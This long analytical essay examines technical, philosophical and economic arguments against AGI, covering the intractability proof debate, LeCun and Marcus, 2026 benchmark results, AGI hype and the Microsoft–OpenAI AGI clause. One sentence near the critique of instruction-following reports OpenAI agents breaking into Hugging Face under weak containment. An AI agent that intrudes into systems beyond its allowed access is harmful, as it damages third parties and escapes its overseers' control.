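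Gopnik compares language models to libraries and the printing press, which pass on what people have already discovered. Her view suggests that models will be good at imitation and poor at discovery. In 2023 she and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children and language models what someone without a compass could use to draw a circle. The options included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot, which has a round base. The models chose useful but unlikely objects such as the teapot less often than the children did.

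A trade-off between two abilities limits a developer less than it limits a brain of fixed size, because the developer can add computing power or let a model work differently at different times. In the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and lower on none. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 test exploration almost directly. With OpenAI's preferred setup, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people did in these games. If Gopnik's view implies that language models can't explore, it was wrong about Astra.

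Her claim about the concept is harder to test. LeCun similarly said in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and that "general intelligence" is nonsense. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but thought that brains are still extremely general. Even if Gopnik and LeCun are right, a machine could do most people's jobs with a large collection of separate abilities. Their argument would then be an objection to the name AGI rather than a reason to think such a machine is impossible.

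### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

The most ambitious technical objection comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Dreyfus, they accept that human thinking could be a form of computation, and so that a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they claim to prove that engineers can't build one in practice by training a system on data, because the task is intractable.

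Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an input with 100 parts, a method that takes n² steps for n parts needs 10,000 steps, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, and a faster computer barely helps.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with nearly every advantage. She can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method that anyone ever invents. Someone also guarantees that a suitable program exists. From her examples, she has to find a program *A* that fits in her computer's memory and behaves slightly more like a person than random choice would:

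Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do in that situation. If a person might do 2 out of 100 possible things, a program that chooses at random will look human 2% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat 2% by a margin ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the situation's description. This margin may shrink as *n* increases, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

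The proof connects her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives a stream of examples, each pairing a string of *n* zeros and ones with a label, which is a single zero or one. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program beats a coin flip by more than a tiny margin, and the solver must determine which. For strings of 1,000 digits, that margin could be as small as one in three billion. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable.

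The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves her task.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give its examples to her method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that her method produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program must exist, because in the other case no short program could do so well. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
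5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed nobody can do.
6. So no such method exists.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for solving NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it. That is a safe assumption, and the serious dispute is about step 2.

### Where the proof fails

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle needn't relate to human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn how people behave, but Step 2 applies it to an arbitrary stream of zeros and ones on the assumption that it will work there too.

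The proof succeeds if the task is to learn *any* pattern that a fast program could produce, which is much harder than imitating people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are infeasible to learn from examples. The proof doesn't show that learning only human behaviour is hard.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

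ImageNet is learnable because photographs have a lot of structure. For example, nearby points tend to have similar colours. The networks that succeeded in 2012 had a design that suited images. Human behaviour also has structure, in that someone choosing a chess move nearly always picks a legal one. A learning method that suits this structure could succeed even though no method can learn everything.

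Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that people, with pen and paper, can carry out any procedure a computer can, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in the puzzle. For instance, a person could encrypt a message, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that leaving the key out of the data makes the test unnatural, and that people mostly follow procedures somebody has already written down. If the training data include a working program for a procedure, a machine doesn't have to rediscover the procedure from its outputs.

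Children are also a problem for the proof. A child learns to behave like a human being from a few years of examples, so something that starts with the right kind of brain can learn human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that engineers don't have such a brain to start from. But they then need evidence that engineers can't find a design that works as well, and the theorem doesn't provide it.

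Guerzhoy's rebuttal leaves open whether AGI is possible, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that a few years of rising scores can't prove AGI inevitable.

Even a repaired proof would leave several routes to AGI open. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at work, and such systems needn't behave like people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself and became much stronger than any human player. The theorem also concerns how fast the difficulty grows, so it can't establish when the task becomes too hard. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that very simple situations may be manageable and say that situations of real human complexity are not, but they don't calculate where the boundary lies.

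They also predict that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only in undemanding tests. This is partly right, since models that write difficult proofs still make mistakes no competent person would make. But they add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", which means that no test a machine passes could count as evidence against their prediction.

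### Are language models the wrong route?

LeCun and Gary Marcus think that AGI, or something close to it, is possible but that language models won't get there. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. He told Wired that language models are getting really good at writing code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports a slightly milder view from June, when he said that building better language models could be one path forward but "kind of a slow way". In July he was again calling them a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

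One of his arguments, based on quantities of data, is that a machine needs to learn from the physical world as well as from words. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the eyes have sent the brain roughly 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind grow up just as intelligent as other children, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most.

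LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens has a probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ of being right. With *e* at 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and almost zero for 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but a model that can find and fix its mistakes makes far fewer irrecoverable ones, and further training can reduce *e*.

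AMI Labs is trying to build "world models", which predict what will happen next, including the consequences of a system's own actions. A camera pointed at a tree records thousands of leaves moving in ways that nobody could predict. A world model is meant to ignore those details and predict what matters for action, such as whether a branch will fall. This may be a better route, but LeCun gave no date for the first such model when he raised the money.

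Marcus's main complaint is about generalisation. In a January interview with the Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (*마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"*), he called language models pattern recognisers that tend to fail in situations unlike those in their training data. He thinks AGI will require combining neural networks more closely with older symbolic AI, which handles explicit rules and facts, and that it will probably also require ideas nobody has had yet.

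He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by scaling, which means using more data and computing power. In a talk quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, and that trends can end. He is right about that, but deep learning's abilities have grown greatly since he said it was "hitting a wall" in the title of a 2022 essay.

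Both men's position depends on what counts as a language model. Developers now train their models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and let them run code and use search engines. In 2025 Marcus argued that models which use code vindicate his call for symbolic AI. If so, he was right about language models on their own, but companies have already adopted part of his remedy, so his argument no longer shows that they are taking the wrong approach.

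### The record since 2023

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, along with METR's time horizon estimates, bear directly on these predictions. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose hardest problems, Tier 4, are at research level. QbitAI reported the FrontierMath scores in September 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

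| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.50% (best model at its launch, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model at its launch, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released in March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026) |

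ARC-AGI-3 is most relevant to Marcus's argument about unfamiliar situations. But developers knew what kind of game to expect by September, so some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games.

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. Faulty problems probably lowered the early score, but they can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Mathematics also provides evidence from outside benchmarks. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

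METR's figures count against LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Toby Ord has suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. If so, a 3.5-minute horizon means a failure rate of about 18% a minute, and a 16-hour horizon means about 0.07%. Errors still accumulate, but in about three years developers cut the rate to less than 1/200 of what it was.

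Nobody can say exactly how long the horizon is now. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it currently has too few long tasks. In March it also corrected its method, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software work, and a model that can finish those won't necessarily manage a project where the aims change and colleagues disagree.

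### What still supports the sceptics

A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and most employers expect a far higher success rate. If Ord's assumption holds, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. It would finish a task that takes a person a 40-hour week only about 18% of the time. Help Net Security reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its agents completed successfully in 2026 needed human intervention.

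Research is also harder to score than mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Astra. Still, the study suggests that a model can carry out every technical step of a project without producing work that experts accept.

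Some benchmarks have turned out to be much less reliable than they looked. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark companies had long used to compare models' programming skills. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty tests lowered models' scores and the leaked problems raised them, so the scores are hard to interpret.

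Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object to relying on benchmarks at all. They accept that models have solved some open mathematical problems, but say that people who infer general intelligence from such successes confuse intelligence with a sophisticated statistical approximation of it. They ask for flexible competence in new situations and freedom from systematic failures, which are reasonable demands that researchers can test. The word "approximation" adds little to these demands, because if a system met them, it is not clear how calling it a mere approximation would help anyone predict its behavior.

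In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus repeats that language models are unreliable and poor at following instructions. He allows that they may be improving and cites business results, but he doesn't measure how often they fail to follow instructions. The one mistake he admits is that he greatly underestimated how long high company valuations would last.

LeCun partly disagrees with him about instructions. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames badly designed containment. According to R&D World, even OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who said in the spring that AGI was 70 to 80% complete, expected it to remain "jagged", or much better at some tasks than at others. Brockman, a leading optimist, therefore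 agrees with the sceptics that the machines are uneven, but they disagree about whether more of the same work will fill the gaps.

### "It can't be built" and "it shouldn't be the goal"

Better AI systems weaken the claim that AGI can't be built, but they don't refute the claim that it shouldn't be the goal, which is a judgement about what is worth doing. People who combine the two claims risk being proved wrong on a technical point that their objection to the goal doesn't depend on. For example, someone who opposes AGI because it would concentrate power doesn't help her case by insisting that language models can't plan.

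Neither claim implies the other. LeCun and Marcus both doubt the current route to human-level AI, but LeCun has raised a billion dollars to reach it by a different one. Even a goal that nobody can reach may be worth pursuing for what people find on the way. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who never turned lead into gold but did develop useful techniques such as distillation. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that their collider had turned lead into gold. This showed that the alchemists' goal was possible, but the collider made only about 29 trillionths of a gram over several years, far too little to be a practical source of gold.

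Van Rooij and colleagues make one argument against the goal that doesn't depend on their proof. They want AI to help explain how people think, and they point out that different procedures can give the same result. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order or by inserting each item into its proper place, and someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell which method it used. Similarly, a machine could match people at every task and still leave psychologists not knowing how people do it.

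## Who gains from the promise of AGI, and does the pursuit pay?

People can make money from the promise of AGI long before anyone builds it. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* calls this the largest funding round a private technology start-up had ever managed, and says its explicit purpose was to pay for AGI research. Critics of the industry ask how a machine that didn't exist could attract so much money, while economists have asked whether anyone besides the companies and their investors will be better off.

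### What talk of inevitability buys

In *The AGI Mythology* (2025), the AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI arriving soon wins companies investment, government support and authority over other experts. It draws on statements by chief executives, press reports and surveys of researchers, but doesn't explain how it chose these sources.

Even an investor who doubts that a company will build AGI may want to buy its shares. Suppose a fund manager thinks the company has only a 1% chance of building AGI first, but that the winner would be worth $20 trillion. That chance alone is worth $200 billion. If she also believes that somebody is bound to build AGI, she expects other investors to profit without her if she stays out.

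Governments hear a similar argument, that restraining their own companies will only hand AGI to a rival. AI Now says that under both Biden and Trump the American government became the industry's "chief enabler", through investment, executive power and a failure to regulate. This overstates how alike the two presidents were. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Trump order that AI Now cites refers to America's "global AI dominance" and never mentions AGI. Rivalry with China might have produced the same lenient rules even if nobody had promised more than better chatbots.

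AI Now also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for military advantages and worried that Japan would dominate AI. The programme missed its targets. But its planners had promised specific machines, including a self-driving army vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots, so the case shows that governments can waste money on well-defined AI goals too.

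AI Now's point about expertise is stronger. If AGI is supposed to solve every problem, people may be tempted to stop consulting those who know most about each one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway and that AI has a better chance of solving it. An AGI might design a cheaper solar panel, but governments would still have to agree on who pays to move people out of flooded towns. Outsiders can also get the science wrong. Researchers claimed in *Nature* that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, but two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work.

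### Two essays about the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examines how company leaders make AGI seem inevitable. The title refers to a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared, institutionally backed picture of the future a technology will bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea by comparing how the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power. Barkett applies it to two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He uses critical discourse analysis, which involves reading a text closely to see how its wording supports someone's authority.

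Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays:

- The writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei complains about AI leaders who sound like prophets before forecasting the defeat of most diseases.
- The writer presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
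- The writer admits a risk and quickly moves past it. Altman answers worries about jobs by saying that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- The writer makes his company seem necessary without mentioning its commercial interests. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean either humanity or the company.

The second move matters most for the case against AGI as a goal. Companies decide how much to spend on AGI, and governments decide whether to let them. Treating AGI as simply what comes next hides these choices and makes opposition seem futile.

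Barkett sometimes sees more inevitability in a text than its author claims. Amodei writes that humanity was heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett quotes this sentence as an example of making the future seem inevitable, although Amodei is denying inevitability. Barkett also says Amodei's caveats do nothing to narrow his predictions, but the limits Amodei describes, such as the time clinical trials take, lengthen his forecast.

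Barkett's larger claim is that the position of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic pushes them towards this way of talking, whoever runs them. Two essays can't establish that, especially as Barkett chose both because they were of this kind. Mark Zuckerberg published a similar essay about "personal superintelligence" in 2025 and contrasted Meta with others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work. So a company leader can write about the future of humanity and still mention the competition.

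Barkett also concedes that the analysis shows what the essays are designed to do, not whether readers believe them. The polling on superintelligence suggests that many Americans don't believe them, since only 5% wanted developers to build it as quickly as possible.

Barkett proposes creating settings in which AI companies have to present their interests openly as interests. A stock-market flotation, which OpenAI has been preparing for, would do a little of this, because American law requires a company selling shares to the public to explain in detail how it might fail. But these disclosures protect potential investors, so people who expect to lose their jobs to the company's product need a different forum.

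### Promises that are hard to check

*Deep Hype*, a theoretical paper by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, tries to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted. Ordinary hype rises around a product and falls when the product disappoints. In "deep hype", people promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so their claims are almost impossible to check now and the excitement can continue for years.

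Belsunces goes through statements and documents from prominent people in AI and sorts the uncertainties they rely on into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each uncertainty leaves room for hope. A company working on AGI can change its product, customers and deadline without abandoning its promise, whereas an insulin company can fail in only a few ways, and everyone can see when it does.

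The paper's evidence on deadlines is weaker than its theory. It lists forecasts by Shane Legg, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and says that such shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition. But most of the list shows different people disagreeing, not one person changing a forecast. In 2011 Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and he was still saying so twelve years later. Supporting the claim about funding would require comparing each person's successive forecasts with when their company raised money.

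The argument about regulation has a similar problem. Belsunces treats Altman's warnings to the US Senate in 2023 and Marc Andreessen's opposition to regulation as ways the technology elite shapes the rules for its own benefit. Both men may have been doing that. But if asking for rules and opposing them both count as evidence, it is hard to see what a company leader could say that would count against the theory. A better test is which rules a company supports once legislators have drafted them, and what those rules would cost it.

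The paper also calls AGI a fiction, partly on the grounds that it isn't technically feasible. Systems like GPT-6 Astra have made that a risky assumption, and the paper's theory doesn't depend on it. Sociologists who study expectations have long pointed out that a promise can attract the money and talent that make it come true. For decades, chipmakers planned their research to keep up with Moore's law, which helped the trend continue. Investors can be right to believe in AGI even if the people promising it exaggerate.

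### The $100 billion definition

A vague goal is less convenient when a contract depends on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would lapse. This let OpenAI keep AGI for the benefit of humanity, but it also meant that OpenAI might cut off its main investor by announcing it had achieved AGI.

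*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened next. The $100 billion in the companies' 2023 agreement was roughly the total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, according to documents reported by the technology news site The Information. Those profits were only one requirement for AGI, although AI Now and others treat the figure as the whole definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says they were added to the familiar condition that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

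The profit requirement protects investors, since OpenAI couldn't end the arrangement by declaring AGI before it could pay them in full. But it doesn't measure intelligence, because a machine that cured malaria would score nothing if OpenAI gave the treatment away.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified the declaration. A few experts could therefore have ended valuable payments by deciding a question on which researchers still disagree.

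The companies removed this risk on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments, subject to a total cap, now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the AGI clause is gone and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The Brazilian magazine Exame concludes that AGI now has an almost purely narrative role (*OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação*, 2026).

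This history complicates the claim in *Deep Hype* that ambiguity benefits investors. Ambiguity may help a company attract investors, but Microsoft, with a stake worth about $135 billion, was willing to give up exclusive rights partly to get rid of it.

### Replacing workers or extending what they can do

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that society can end up worse off even if AI companies deliver what they promise. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers and companies put too much effort into imitating people and too little into helping them do new things.

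His argument about power starts with wages:

1. A machine that does the same work as a person can replace that person, so its cost limits what an employer will pay. If software translates contracts as well as a translator for $5,000 a year, few firms will pay a translator $60,000.
2. A machine that extends what a person can do makes their work more valuable while the employer still needs them, so they can ask for a share of the gain.
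3. If most machines replace people, income and bargaining power move from workers to the owners of the machines.
4. Workers who lose economic power also lose political influence, so they become less able to vote or negotiate their way to a fairer arrangement.

The fourth step makes it a trap. A country could in theory tax the owners and share the proceeds, but by then the people who need the money would have little power to demand it.

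Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitation produces less wealth than people expect. He imagines that the mythical Greek inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work of his time, such as making pots, weaving tunics and driving carts. The Greeks would still have had no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from things that no ancient worker could have made at any wage.

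OpenAI's charter definition of AGI almost describes the trap. In practice, though, it is hard to separate technologies that replace workers from those that extend them. Cash machines took over a bank teller's most routine task. Between 1988 and 2004, the average American urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened 43% more of them, so the total number of tellers barely changed. The machines replaced some tellers and made others more useful for selling loans.

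This example is less reassuring about AGI. Tellers could move to tasks that cash machines couldn't do, such as selling loans. AGI could take over the new tasks too, because it would match people at nearly everything.

Brynjolfsson has since looked for the effect in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), he, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. It fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they mostly use it for help. In August 2026 the same researchers put young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. This fits the theory, but employers may also have hired fewer young programmers for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or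 overhiring during the pandemic.

### Why the gains may come slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AGI's arrival would transform the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a new method, developing products that use it, and the slow process in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work.

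Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories had large gains in productivity only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings and managers who thought differently.

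Hospitals, courts and banks have another reason to move slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of the cases. A hospital that has had this experience will test the next tool for longer, even if it does well on benchmarks.

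They also warn against measuring AI adoption by the number of users. A 2024 survey found that almost 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it helped with at most 3.5% of working hours.

A supporter of AGI can reply that electric motors couldn't help redesign a factory, whereas a machine that could do any office job could read a company's manuals, use its existing software and ask questions when it got stuck. A company could then adopt it almost as fast as it can hire. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends partly on AI remaining worse than a good new employee. But even an excellent new employee can't approve loans alone in the first week, and somebody has to be legally responsible when a loan goes bad. A more capable machine doesn't remove those delays, because they come from other people's need for evidence and accountability.

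### Acemoglu's estimate and what has changed

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the size of the likely gains. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, first circulated the paper in 2024, so its forecast is based on evidence from the GPT-4 era. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of some tasks raises the productivity of the whole economy by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. In the same way, if heating takes 5% of a family's budget and becomes 14% cheaper, the family saves about 0.7% of its budget.

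Acemoglu needed four inputs:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, who judged which tasks language models could speed up |
| Share of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service |
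| Labour's share of the cost of this work | 53.5% | Industry data |

The first two give the share of the economy affected, and the last two give the average saving:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

So productivity would be at most 0.66% higher after ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* converts the lower figure to about 0.05% a year, compared with American productivity growth of about 2% a year since 1947. GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, more than productivity.

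The first input now looks too low because the researchers were judging the language models of early 2023, which couldn't work alone for hours or operate a computer as Astra can.

The second input may have changed most. The study behind it considered systems that companies had to build separately for each use. In its example, a small bakery has five bakers who spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, less than a custom system would cost. Today a baker could photograph the flour and ask a general model, which costs almost nothing to set up, though the bakery would have to find out how often the model was wrong. Generality has economic value here because it spreads the cost of one system across millions of small uses. Critics who want developers to build a separate system for each task need to account for that saving.

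Later evidence on the third input is mixed. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many programmers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI. They were probably benefiting from it, but their reluctance made the benefit harder to measure.

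Suppose that half of all work is now exposed to AI, that half of this is worth automating, and that the saving per task hasn't changed. Productivity would then rise by 3.6% over ten years (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.144). Nobody has measured either share, and the result is sensitive to both. This gain is more than five times Acemoglu's figure but only about a sixth of normal productivity growth over a decade.

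Whatever inputs are chosen, the formula counts only savings on existing tasks, such as Daedalus's cheaper pots. It misses new products and faster science, such as the vaccines. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses the most important channels in a sentence. Acemoglu left these breakthroughs out because he thought they were unlikely to matter much within ten years, which was a reasonable guess in 2024 but is less safe now. Hulten's theorem also works only for small changes. The estimate is therefore evidence about AI that makes some office work cheaper, but it provides almost no evidence about a machine that could do nearly all of that work.

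### Spending and results in 2026

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Even if these figures are somewhat too high, customers are paying more for the products than hype alone can easily explain.

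Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. If that equipment lasts five years, the four companies have to earn $145 billion a year to recover the 2026 investment alone, before they pay for electricity or make any profit. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic together come to about $135 billion, and both companies also have to pay staff and other bills out of that.

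This comparison is rough, because the four companies also use their data centres for advertising, online shopping and other cloud customers. But some of those cloud customers are AI companies. As part of the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft. Microsoft's investment therefore makes sense only if OpenAI can pay, which depends on money from its customers or from further investors who believe in its future.

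The benefit to customers is less clear. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result if companies adopt AI before they reorganize their work around it.

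The 37% figure is a limited measure of benefit. It doesn't distinguish companies that gained a little from those that gained a lot, so the average effect could have grown while the share stayed the same. Companies may also pass their savings on to customers. If every accountancy firm cuts its costs by a fifth and competition forces them all to lower their fees, their profits don't change and their clients gain.

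The best evidence on final results comes from software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A simple bottleneck could explain the first gap. If writing code took 36% of the time needed to release a program, and programmers now did that part 2.8 times as fast, they would release about 30% more:

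1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30

The other 64% of the time would go on things like deciding what to build, checking it and fixing it. If this is roughly right, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% (1 ÷ 0.64) until something sped up the rest. Supporters of AGI can use this argument, because a more general machine could also do the checking and fixing.

More general machines may not increase app downloads. People have limited time to try new apps, and a program has no benefit if nobody uses it, however cheap it was to make. But download counts don't measure all the value of new software, because companies write a great deal of it for their own use.

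### Would commercial success answer the critics?

If OpenAI and its rivals became reliably profitable, that would refute the view that AGI is only a story for investors. *Deep Hype* says that AGI has no clear path to profit, but that claim already looks weaker when applied to the products companies have built while pursuing AGI. Profits would also count against the charge of waste, because customers who keep paying for something usually think it is worth the price.

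The benefit to society could even exceed the revenue. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI followed that pattern, $135 billion of revenue could correspond to trillions of dollars in benefits. But Nordhaus was studying an economy in which consumers also had wages to spend, and someone who loses her job benefits less from cheap software.

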